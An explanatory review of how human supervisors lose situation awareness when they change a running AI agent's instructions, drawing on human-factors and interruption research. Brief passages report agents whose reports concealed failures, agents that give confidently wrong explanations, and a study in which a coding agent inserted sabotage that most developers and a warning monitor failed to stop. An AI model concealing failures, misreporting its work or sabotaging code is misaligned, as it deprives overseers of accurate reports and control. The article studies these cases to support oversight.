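# Changing an AI agent's instructions partway through a task: how human supervisors lose track, and how to prevent it

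## What a supervisor must know before changing a running agent's instructions

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through many actions, such as editing files, running programs or filling in web forms, with little step-by-step direction. Most current agents use a large language model to choose those actions. The agent's supervisor is the person who gives it a task, watches its work and can redirect or stop it. A task may take minutes or hours, and in that time the supervisor may spot an error, remember a condition they left out, or learn something that changes what they want. When they then send a new instruction, the agent has already carried out part of the old one.

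Whether a new instruction has the intended effect depends on which actions the agent has finished, which one it is in the middle of, and what its work so far has changed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this difficulty in cockpits, control rooms and air traffic centres long before language models existed. In what they call supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and occasionally steps in, while a computer continuously senses and acts.

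### The loop and its lasting effects

A language model alone turns text into text. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, describes the loop that makes it an agent. The model infers a next step, carries it out through a tool or interface, observes the result, and uses that result to choose the following step. The paper represents the system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompt, keeps its memory, offers it tools, holds its passwords and decides when to retry or stop. E is the environment where the actions take effect, such as a file system, a website or a laboratory instrument. U is the person or institution that delegates the authority to act.

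Changing instructions is harder for an agent than for a chatbot because the conversation sits in the harness (H), while the effects of the agent's actions sit in the environment (E). Suppose an agent is raising prices in an online shop's catalogue. Once it saves a new price, that price is in the shop's database and customers see it, even if the supervisor deletes the instruction from the conversation. Stopping the model prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. The supervisor can restore the old price, but she cannot as easily recall an email already sent to customers or undo the annoyance of someone who has already paid too much.

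How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Zhu and Cai describe levels of delegated authority, from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing state directly. An agent that only recommends leaves nothing to clean up when the goal changes. Zhu and Cai also observe that much of the evidence on how agents recover from errors comes from settings that an experimenter can reset, unlike a live shop.

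### Three ways to change a task

A mid-task revision is a change to an agent's goal, constraints or plan after the agent has begun to act. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds for InterruptBench, their test of web-browsing agents. An addition supplies a requirement missing from the original request. A revision, in their narrower sense, corrects a mistake in the request. A retraction removes a detail or condition.

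Suppose the manager of the online shop has told an agent to raise the price of every kettle in stock by 10 per cent, and the agent has saved new prices for eighteen of the forty. An addition would be "also label each one 'new price'". A revision would be "I meant 5 per cent". A retraction would be "never mind whether they are in stock, do them all".

All three reach back into finished work. After the addition, the agent has to revisit eighteen pages that lack the label. After the retraction, it has to find the kettles it skipped. The revision is the most treacherous, because an agent could follow it in several ways:

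- It carries on from the nineteenth kettle with the new figure. Eighteen kettles stay 10 per cent dearer and twenty-two become 5 per cent dearer.
- It starts the list again and adds 5 per cent to whatever price it finds. The first eighteen end at 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 times their original price, a rise of 15.5 per cent.
- It repairs the finished work, multiplying each of the eighteen changed prices by 1.05/1.10, or looking up the old prices and starting from those, and then does the rest at 5 per cent.

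Only the repair gives the manager what she wants, but her message doesn't tell the agent to choose it. If she believes the agent hasn't saved any prices yet, she has no reason to say more. Agents tested on InterruptBench don't face this problem, because Zou and colleagues designed its messages not to invalidate progress already made. At work, a supervisor's new instructions may invalidate some of that progress.

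Zou and colleagues call the arrival of such a message an interruption. Older research mostly uses the word for interruptions to a person, and results about one kind do not carry over to the other. The manager's message changes what the agent is trying to do. If a phone call interrupts the manager, the agent keeps working towards the same goal while her knowledge of its progress goes out of date. Studies of interrupted people typically measure how long they take to resume work and what mistakes they make, while studies of interrupted agents measure whether the agent reaches the new goal. One kind of interruption can lead straight to the other. After the call, the manager remembers the 5 per cent and types her correction believing that the agent has done eighteen kettles, when it has now done thirty.

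### Endsley's three levels, put as questions

The manager lacks situation awareness at that moment. The most widely used definition of the concept, published by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley in 1995, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined fourteen systematic reviews of the subject and found that all of them referred to this definition. *Situational Awareness*, an introduction to the topic from the engineering association IEEE, explains that each level depends on those below it. Someone who has missed a fact cannot interpret it, and a forecast based on a wrong interpretation will be right only by luck.

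**Perception.** The supervisor needs to know which actions are complete, which is under way and which are still to come. In the shop, the agent has saved eighteen prices and typed a nineteenth into a form without submitting it. The supervisor can look at the trace, the record of plans, actions and explanations that an agent shows its supervisor, but the trace is only evidence about the environment and can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures. For the same reason, Zhu and Cai argue that a check on an agent's work should compare the observed state with the objective rather than ask the same model whether it succeeded. The manager therefore needs to open the catalogue to see which prices have changed.

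**Comprehension** means understanding how the current situation bears on the goal. The eighteen saved prices were progress while the goal was 10 per cent, but they became errors when the goal changed to 5, even though nothing in the catalogue had changed. So even a supervisor who understood the situation perfectly a minute ago has to work out which finished work still serves the goal she is about to set and which now works against it. She also needs to know whether anyone can reverse the work that no longer fits, and whether a customer or colleague has already relied on it.

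IEEE describes the **projection** level as predicting how the situation will develop if nobody acts. A supervisor who is thinking of stepping in needs that forecast and a second one of what the agent will do after reading her message. The first depends on the agent's plan and sometimes shows that no message is needed, for instance because the agent already intends to add the labels at the end. For the second, she has to guess how the agent will interpret the message (in the shop, whether it will carry on, start again or repair) and how many more prices it will save while she is still typing.

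This is a lot to keep in mind. Mitchell and colleagues say that people who approve an agent's steps one at a time must similarly keep track of its plan, goals, current state and earlier actions. They argue that current interfaces do not support the memory and attention this requires. They base this argument on existing research and did not run an experiment to test it.

### How researchers measure awareness

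A supervisor's knowledge can't be observed directly, so any claim about what she knows depends on how it was measured. Moens and colleagues counted 38 tools for measuring such knowledge in a literature of at least 477 studies. They sorted the tools into questions for the person, self-ratings, observer ratings, and bodily measures such as eye movements.

The best-known tool is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks the participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says that good questions concern things the operator needs to know and have plainly right or wrong answers. With the shop agent, an experimenter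 might pause the loop after the eighteenth price, hide the screen and ask the manager how many prices have changed, which of them a 5 per cent instruction would make wrong, and what the agent will do next. Freezing is awkward in real traffic but should be easier with software that can wait between two actions, although a live website will keep changing in the meantime.

Researchers have tested SAGAT more thoroughly than any rival. In a meta-analysis summarised by Moens and colleagues, it detected a difference predicted by theory in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used the technique as intended. The figure was 64 per cent for the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which questions are asked without pausing the task. These results call for caution because Endsley, who developed SAGAT, wrote the meta-analysis, and because the percentages are calculated as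 if every predicted difference were real. They therefore measure SAGAT's agreement with theory more directly than its accuracy. There is also little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent scores. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, where 0.7 is a common threshold) ranged from 0.373 to 0.723.

Self-ratings are much easier to collect. After the task, participants score their own awareness on a numbered scale, most often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. But people cannot report a gap they do not know about. The manager who thinks the agent has not changed any prices feels fully informed and will rate her awareness highly. Consistent with this, Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between these ratings and the answers to factual questions, while the ratings did vary with people's confidence and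 perceived workload. Participants whose task went well may also rate their awareness highly even when it was poor. The comparison comes from another of Endsley's reviews, and a lack of correlation doesn't by itself show which measure is at fault. But an experimenter can check an answer about the number of changed prices, unlike a feeling of being well informed.

In a third method, the experimenter plants a change or an error in the task, such as a kettle priced at £3 instead of £30, and records whether the supervisor notices it and how quickly. The test is closer to real oversight because no question draws her attention to the spot. But it covers only the facts the experimenter changed, and a supervisor may notice the £3 price and not report it because she thinks it is a promotion. Moens and colleagues warn against using performance in general to measure awareness, because what people do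 also depends on factors other than what they know.

No published experiment appears to have used any of these methods to measure what a supervisor knows before and after redirecting a language-model agent. For now, claims about a supervisor's awareness in that situation are inferences from studies of pilots, drivers, controllers and operators of other machines.

### Is awareness a cause or only a label?

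Some human-factors researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned of circular reasoning in which awareness becomes the cause of itself. For example, we might say that a supervisor sent an agent the instruction that ruined the catalogue because she had lost situation awareness, when our only evidence that she had lost it is that she sent the instruction. Flach still accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon, one that should prompt researchers to look for the causal links between a system's design and the resulting performance.

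In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency, the supposed tendency of people to relax when automation works well, as their main example of a folk model. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommended studying the characteristics of performance and focusing less on inferred states of mind.

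In a 2008 reply, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments, along with behavioural, physiological and subjective measures supplemented by computer models, and argued that the concepts can be falsified and are distinct from performance. Their distinction between the concepts and performance removes the circularity Flach identified. If an experimenter can establish what the supervisor knew before she sent her instruction, the claim that she did not know eighteen prices had changed can be tested separately from the outcome, and it may be false even though the catalogue is ruined.

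Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of r = 0.26 between measures of awareness and performance, with a plausible range for single effects from −0.15 to 0.60. The correlation should be far higher if awareness were merely another name for good performance, so this finding supports those who defend awareness as a separate concept. But awareness scores account on average for only about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26 squared is about 0.07), and Bakdash and colleagues conclude that raising awareness may not meaningfully improve results. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association, a somewhat more favourable result.

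Researchers also disagree about whether situation awareness belongs to people or to systems. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, argues that systems lose it and people do not. On that view, the manager didn't know about the eighteen prices partly because of her screen, which may have shown a scrolling log but no count of saved changes. The idea suits agents well because so much of what a supervisor could know reaches her only through the trace.

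Despite these criticisms, Endsley's levels are still useful as a list of questions to answer before sending an instruction, and somebody can check each answer against the environment. They are much less useful for judging the supervisor afterwards. Awareness and performance are only loosely related, so even if a display helps people answer the questions correctly, it still has to be tested to see whether they then send better instructions.

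## How supervisors lose track of what an agent has done

A supervisor is often best informed when she hands a task over. When the manager of the online shop sets her agent to work on the kettles, she has just been through the price list, and she watches the first few product pages open and close. The new prices are right, so she turns to her email. At first she looks back every few minutes, and later only when she happens to think of it. By then she is reading the last line of the log instead of the pages. No error message has appeared, so she assumes all is well. By the time she thinks of the 5 per cent, her picture of the catalogue may be twenty minutes old, although nothing has failed and nobody has interrupted her.

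Her behaviour is reasonable, because if she watched every page she might as well change the prices herself. But by saving that time, she misses what she will need to know if she wants to change the task.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. Under what she called the "classic" approach, designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. But operators get the experience they need for this by doing routine work, so better automation leaves them with less practice when it fails.

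Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a related idea in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). A person is out of the loop when she no longer follows an automated process closely enough to step in well. The experimenters varied how much control participants kept over navigation decisions made with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a narrow field. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information more passively when they watch a machine decide than when they decide themselves. If so, showing the shop manager more of the agent's work may not be enough to keep her informed.

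*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) is a meta-analysis of such experiments. It found that more automation improved performance as long as the automation worked. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse. More automation also went with lower situation awareness. The losses were most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Language-model agents go further, since they also carry out the actions they select. But the experiments mostly concern people who have to take over from a broken machine, whereas the shop manager wants to redirect an agent that is working as she asked. She needs much of the same knowledge, but no one has shown that lacking it hurts her in the same way.

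Long hours of supervision also change what people notice. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022), a review of research on mental fatigue, distinguishes attention that people direct deliberately from attention that a conspicuous event captures. In one experiment it describes, prolonged work on a test reduced deliberate attention but left the other kind unchanged. In another, participants who had first done tiring mental work explored a complex computer interface less systematically than rested ones. A tired supervisor may therefore still notice a red error message but be less inclined to open a product page and look for a mistake that has set off no alarm. The review also describes a Panamanian passenger ship whose crew trusted its automatic navigation for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground at a cost of more than $7 million. The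 laboratory participants worked continuously, often for an hour or more, so someone who glances at an agent between other jobs may be less tired than they were.

### Agents write faster than people read

The manager would have a lot to follow if she tried to track everything the agent does. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed June 2026 records from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Their sample covers 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to a language model, an average of nearly 60 calls per session. Users typed comparatively few messages, and after each one the agent alternated between calling the model and using tools.

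Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected more detailed records from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. Half of all requests needed two tool calls or fewer, while a tenth needed 30 or more. The median speed at which the models produced text was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

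*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents at once, compared these speeds with a reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second. That number comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a meta-analysis of 190 studies, which put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, converted at 0.75 words per token. The models therefore write between six and nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and even at 300 a reader reaches only about a fifth of the slower model's speed.

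However, the ratio exaggerates the problem for a supervisor. The token counts include the models' reasoning, which both companies encrypt in the session records Zhu and colleagues used. For Codex, reasoning made up about 41 per cent of output. The speeds also apply only while a model is generating text, and an agent spends part of its time waiting for tools to finish.

It is fairer to compare times over a whole request. The total output in *TraceLab* divided by the number of requests is roughly 4,800 tokens. A developer would need about 15 minutes to read them all, or 9 minutes if 41 per cent are hidden, while the agent took an average of 4.3 minutes per request. This is a rough estimate, because a few very large requests pull up the averages and Claude's records do not report how much of the output was reasoning. It also leaves out the files and command results that the agent read, and it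 generously assumes that people read program code as fast as prose. Even so, a developer who tried to read everything would fall further behind with each request.

Supervisors don't need to read everything an agent has done. The shop manager could learn how many prices have changed from a single accurate line. But a supervisor who samples the work has to choose which parts to examine closely before she knows where the mistakes are.

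### Flawed code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people make that decision. They first interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less when a task mattered little, when time was short, or after repeated success. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," said one. Some knew they were checking less, but others realised how little they had checked only when something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

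For the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic skill in the programming language Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The experimenters arranged for three kinds of result:

- In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code.
- In two, its code had a silent defect. It passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case.
- In two, the code was wrong, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

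Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They did three tasks, one of each kind, saw how well their solutions had done, and then did three more.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They had little sense of when they had missed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Seeing their first-round failures did not significantly change their confidence in the second round.

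In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more checking than was required, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge would not necessarily have revealed this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the code in 26. (They fixed two more defects in other ways.) In the five tasks where they had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant, they had reached perception, the first of Endsley's levels, but not comprehension.

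Skill in Python helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57 per cent of their silent defects and the six beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use does not seem to teach people how to check an agent's work. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they did not (5.8 minutes), though part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

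Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure made people more watchful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after one with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence that a single success restores complacency, because the samples are small. Only six people contributed the 11 tasks, and one more fix would have doubled the rate in that group. The paper's totals also disagree slightly. It gives an overall rate of 40 per cent for silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, while 12 and 1 make 13. Participants fixed about 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the failure's effect wearing off would not explain a fall to 9 per cent. Task difficulty, which varied a great deal, may explain some of the drop, although the difference remained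 after a statistical adjustment for it.

A warning does not guarantee attention either. In *Coding with "Enemy"* (Ye and colleagues, 2026), an experiment cited by Long and colleagues, 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Some said they had not thought much about the warnings.

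The tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* were short, and the experimenters planted defects that varied so much in difficulty that participants fixed 8 per cent of them in one task and 75 per cent in another. More importantly, participants judged code that the agent had already written for a goal that did not change. The experiment shows that people often accept flawed work with confidence. Doing so probably also leads them to give a running agent worse instructions, but the experiment did not test this.

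### What developers look at instead

Participants in laboratory studies know that someone is watching them, and they have no other work to do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversaw agents in their jobs. All but one used agents several times a week. Before the agent started, they put much of their effort into writing standing instructions, drafting a plan with the agent and dividing large tasks into small ones. They also put effort into reviewing the results, but most of them rarely watched the agent while it worked.

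When the developers did look at a running agent, they skimmed its log or relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring was unnecessary because the tasks were small. A mistake in a five-minute task does little harm, and the developer will soon see it in the result. This reasoning applies less to longer tasks, and agents have become able to work unaided for much longer since the interviews took place in July and August 2025.

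During review, many developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. They had often helped to write the plan and could read it far more quickly than the code. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." But a plan records only what the agent intended to do before it started. Suppose the shop agent planned to open each kettle's page, raise the price and save. If three pages failed to load and the agent moved on, the plan would look the same. A manager who relied on it and wrote "bring the ones you've done down to 5 per cent" would wrongly assume that this included those three kettles. One developer who turned to the agent's explanations instead estimated that they were wrong about a tenth of the time, and said that the agent sounded just as confident when they were.

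Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, a belief that made the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* easy to miss. Several recognised that relying on tests works only if the tests are good. When the agent used a programming library or language they did not know, and they were least able to check its work, some felt they had no choice but to trust it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as practical adaptations by people who cannot inspect everything, rather than as laziness. Some developers were much stricter when more was at stake. One who worked on code that belonged to a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same technology company as the researchers,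 so the balance between strict and relaxed oversight may differ elsewhere.

Distance from the code caused trouble when developers wanted to change something. One recalled spending quite a bit of time working out code they had not written, just to make a very small change such as a different font size. Another had given up on redirecting agents that had gone off course, because supplying the right context partway through didn't bring them back. That developer stopped the agent, rewrote the request and started again. These are two people's recollections, but they are among the few pieces of evidence in this research about changing an agent's work and not just judging it.

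### When a summary replaces the supervisor's own picture

One remedy is to have software keep track of the agent and show the supervisor what matters. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that did this for several agents at once, using short progress summaries that updated automatically. Sixteen developers worked in 20-minute blocks with and without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their awareness of overall progress at 6.06 with the dashboard and 3.44 without it. They rated how well they had redirected the agents at 4.13 with it and 3.94 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

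The developers' comments suggest a reason. Without the dashboard, they had to go from window to window to work out what each agent was doing and how far it had got. This was tedious, but two of them said it reinforced their memory of the work. With the dashboard, they did less of this. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation", and another compared it to an engineer's promotion to manager, with more attention to goals and less knowledge of the detail needed to step in when an agent ran into trouble. This resembles the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described, except that the developers had handed over tracking the work as well as doing it.

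The study cannot establish that the dashboard made participants lose detailed knowledge. Long and colleagues collected ratings and did not test what participants knew about the code, and 20 minutes leaves little time to forget anything. Participants also completed more tasks with the dashboard, and 14 of the 16 preferred it. But a supervisor can know that an agent is 80 per cent finished without knowing which files it has changed or why.

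## What interruptions and narrowed attention do to oversight

The shop manager can lose track of her agent when her attention drifts, but also when something interrupts her. Suppose she notices in the log that the agent has priced a travel kettle at £340 instead of £34. She is about to open the product page when her phone rings.

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, set out a timeline for episodes like this one. Applied to the manager, it runs as follows:

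1. The phone rings. Until she answers, she has a few seconds in which she can still think about the kettle. Trafton and colleagues call this interval the interruption lag.
2. She picks up, and her attention switches to the caller.
3. She deals with the caller's missing delivery while the agent goes on saving prices.
4. She hangs up and turns back to the screen. The resumption lag starts here.
5. She works out what she was doing and what she meant to do next.
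6. She opens the travel kettle's page. This first action on the interrupted task ends the resumption lag.

Experimenters like the resumption lag because a computer can time it, usually from the moment the original task reappears on the screen to the first click or keystroke, whether or not that action is correct. If the manager forgets the kettle and types "looks good, carry on" after two seconds, her resumption lag is very short even though her mistake leaves her with a £340 travel kettle.

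### Why an unfinished intention fades

Psychologists once commonly assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a special store, where the previous goal is always ready when the current one is done. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that goals are ordinary memories and fade like any others. In their theory each memory has a level of activation, and when someone asks herself what she was doing, she recalls whichever goal is most active at that instant. They calculate activation as

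m = ln(n/√T)

where n is the number of times she has retrieved the goal and T is the goal's age in seconds.

If the manager has thought "check the travel kettle" six times in the nine seconds since she saw the price, then m = ln(6/3) = ln 2, or about 0.69. She then spends 27 seconds on the call without thinking about the kettle. n is still 6, but T is now 36, so m = ln(6/6) = 0. In the theory, zero is the threshold below which she cannot retrieve a memory without help. To keep m at 0.69, she would have had to think of the goal six more times during the call.

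A more active goal can also keep her from remembering the kettle. If she decided nine seconds ago to ring the courier and has thought of it six times, that goal has an activation of 0.69 and the kettle has 0, so the courier comes to mind when she hangs up. Activation also fluctuates at random, so she may sometimes recall the weaker goal instead.

The formula simplifies an equation from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. In that equation, every past retrieval adds an amount that shrinks with the square root of its age. The simplification assumes evenly spaced retrievals. Trafton and colleagues say it works reasonably well for spans of up to a few tens of seconds, so it isn't suited to calculating what a supervisor remembers after an hour-long meeting.

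An old goal can become the most active one again if the person sees or thinks of a cue linked to it, because attending to the cue adds activation. The link forms only if she has the cue and the goal in mind together, which has to happen before she turns away. If the manager writes "£340?" on a scrap of paper while the phone is ringing, seeing the note later can bring back her intention. The line in the log could do the same, but by the time she returns the agent has probably written enough new lines to push it off the screen.

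Altmann and Trafton tested the theory by simulating how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs and must repeatedly set aside one goal to pursue another. They estimated that fixing a goal in memory takes a second or two. Trafton and Harrison (2023) used the theory in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* to model how people remember to do something later.

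Trafton and colleagues looked for this kind of preparation in an experiment with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Participants planned tank missions in a computer game, and the software switched each of them to a radar task 30 times, for about half a minute each time. Eight got an eight-second warning before each switch and nine got none, and all of them thought aloud. Those with a warning prepared for their return on 13.5 of the 30 occasions on average, compared with 3.1 for the others. A typical remark showing preparation was a resolution to reduce a tank's munitions after the interruption. Nearly four-fifths of such remarks concerned something visible on the screen.

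In the first of three 20-minute sessions, warned participants resumed the task faster than unwarned ones. By the second, the unwarned participants had improved so much that the difference was no longer statistically significant, though an experiment with 17 people could easily have missed a small difference. The warning lasted eight seconds but saved only about four. Trafton and colleagues thought a warning of one or two seconds should work as well.

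### Seconds in the laboratory, longer at a desk

Four years later, Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, repeated the exercise with 375 students and 13,377 interruptions of 30 to 45 seconds. They timed the first ten responses after each interruption. Participants responded slowly at first and sped up over about 15 seconds, losing four to five seconds in all. The resumption lag, which covers only the first response, therefore misses part of the lost time.

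Altmann and Trafton suggest that recovery is gradual because a person recalls a complex task piece by piece, and each piece helps her recall the next. In their model, a response takes F × e^(−A) seconds, where F sets the overall pace and A is the help from pieces already recalled. With values close to those that fitted the students' data (F = 4, with each link half as strong as the one before), A is 0 for the first response, 0.5 for the second and 0.75 for the third. The predicted times are 4.0, 2.4 and 1.9 seconds, levelling off near 1.5. Longer warnings again helped only a little, with four extra seconds of warning saving about one second.

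A loss of five seconds would hardly matter to the shop manager, but programmers at work seem to need longer to resume a task. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2009) examined 10,000 recorded programming sessions. According to the summary in *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026), programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute, and usually navigated and searched for the context of their task first. This suggests that the first useful edit comes well after a programmer returns to the task. The delay is not a direct measure of harm, because someone who rereads code before changing it may be working sensibly.

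The students also had an advantage that the programmers and the manager could not count on. The tank game came back exactly as they had left it, so if they remembered it accurately, they knew its current state. An agent, however, keeps working while its supervisor is away. Hapuarachchi and Edwards give the example of someone who asks an agent to keep line breaks in a worksheet's preview and in the exported PDF, then leaves for a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview. Even if she remembers perfectly that she asked for both, she still has to discover that the PDF was not fixed and decide what to tell the agent next.

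Hapuarachchi and Edwards have planned, but not yet run, an experiment on such returns. Participants will succeed only if they state the original goal, explain what has changed and give an appropriate next instruction. That would come much closer than the resumption lag to measuring what a supervisor needs before revising instructions mid-task.

### Interrupted air traffic controllers

Few experiments on interruption have measured situation awareness itself. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports two that did. The participants, all men who had recently graduated in air traffic management, guided simulated aircraft to a landing.

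In the first experiment, 22 of the 44 participants had to answer a phone call and pass on a message as the third aircraft entered its final approach, which took about 15 seconds. The other 22 worked without interruption and, the paper's wording suggests, took the same call at the end. All 44 then completed the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, the self-rating scale that tends not to agree with factual questions. The interrupted group averaged 73.2 and the uninterrupted group 86.4, a difference of about one standard deviation (Cohen's d = −1.01), which psychologists regard as large.

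The second experiment split 80 participants into four groups of 20 and varied whether the main task and the interruption were visual or auditory. The main task used either the radar screen or a radio conversation with a pilot. The interruption was either the phone call or a picture puzzle, in which participants had 15 seconds to find nine heads hidden in a drawing of a tree. The phone-call averages below are calculated from the overall means that Zhou and colleagues report.

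| Main task | Interrupted by picture puzzle | Interrupted by phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Radar screen | 50.3 | 72.3 |
| Radio conversation | 74.5 | 66.5 |

Ratings were lower when the interruption used the same sense as the main task, and lowest by far when participants had to look away from the radar at something else. The interaction between the sense used for the task and the sense used for the interruption was strong, accounting for roughly a third of the variation in scores (η² = 0.33). Since people supervise agents mostly by reading, an incoming email may disturb them more than a phone call. The second experiment had no uninterrupted group, so it did not measure how much any of these interruptions reduced awareness.

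A more serious problem with the scale is that it adds a person's rated understanding to the attention she had available, then subtracts the attention the situation demanded. A phone call during a landing demands attention, so it can lower a controller's score even if she knows as much about the aircraft as before. Zhou and colleagues report only the totals. Participants also gave their ratings after the last aircraft had landed, rather than when they returned to the task, when a gap in their knowledge would have mattered most. The experiments show that interrupted trainees felt less on top of the situation, but not whether they knew less.

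### Absorbed in the wrong window

People can also miss events on the screen in front of them. Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander (2009) wrote about attentional tunnelling, in which someone focuses on one source of information, explanation or goal for too long, given the likely consequences of neglecting others. They were concerned with pilots, who may miss something important outside the window while studying a vivid cockpit display.

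Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, found similar behaviour by accident. She had 42 Navy personnel supervise simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight and redirect them when the battle changed, which resembles redirecting an agent. Questions from a superior, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, appeared in a chat window on the same display. Cummings measured workload by how quickly the participants answered and situation awareness by how accurately they answered.

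Cummings repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and that the chat was their least important task, but many answered every question while an urgent redirection waited. She counted participants as fixated if they were still replying ten seconds after notice of a redirection. Fixation correlated with worse overall performance (r = −0.29) and remained a significant predictor after she accounted for other factors.

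A correlation of that size accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in performance, and it does not show that the chat caused the poor scores. People who were struggling with the missiles may have turned to questions they could answer. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. Her p-value of 0.008 is also too small for a correlation of that size among 42 independent scores, so she presumably counted more than one test session per person. The behaviour is still striking, because participants knew which task mattered more. Cummings also raises the possibility that the questions meant to measure awareness reduced it.

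A supervisor who looks up from such a distraction may still not see what has changed. In research on change blindness, Ronald Rensink and colleagues (1997) showed people two alternating versions of a photograph, with a brief blank screen between them. Viewers often took a long time to find a large difference that was obvious once they knew where it was. A change normally creates movement that draws the eye, but the blank screen hid that movement. When the manager returns to a catalogue page that reloaded during her call, she sees plausible prices but no movement, and she can't compare them with the earlier list.

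Writing a new instruction takes concentration, and the manager isn't watching the log while she decides what she wants and how to put it. The averages in *TraceLab* imply about one tool call every 24 seconds. At that pace, an agent takes about five more actions while its supervisor spends two minutes on a message, and any of them may affect what the message should say. This risk, too, is an inference from the missile study and research on pilots.

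### What people do while an agent runs

Many interruptions in agent work come from supervisors looking for something else to do. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about their most recent waits for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. These waits typically lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes. The users found it hard to predict how long a task would take, and one said it might be "within five seconds, or like an hour".

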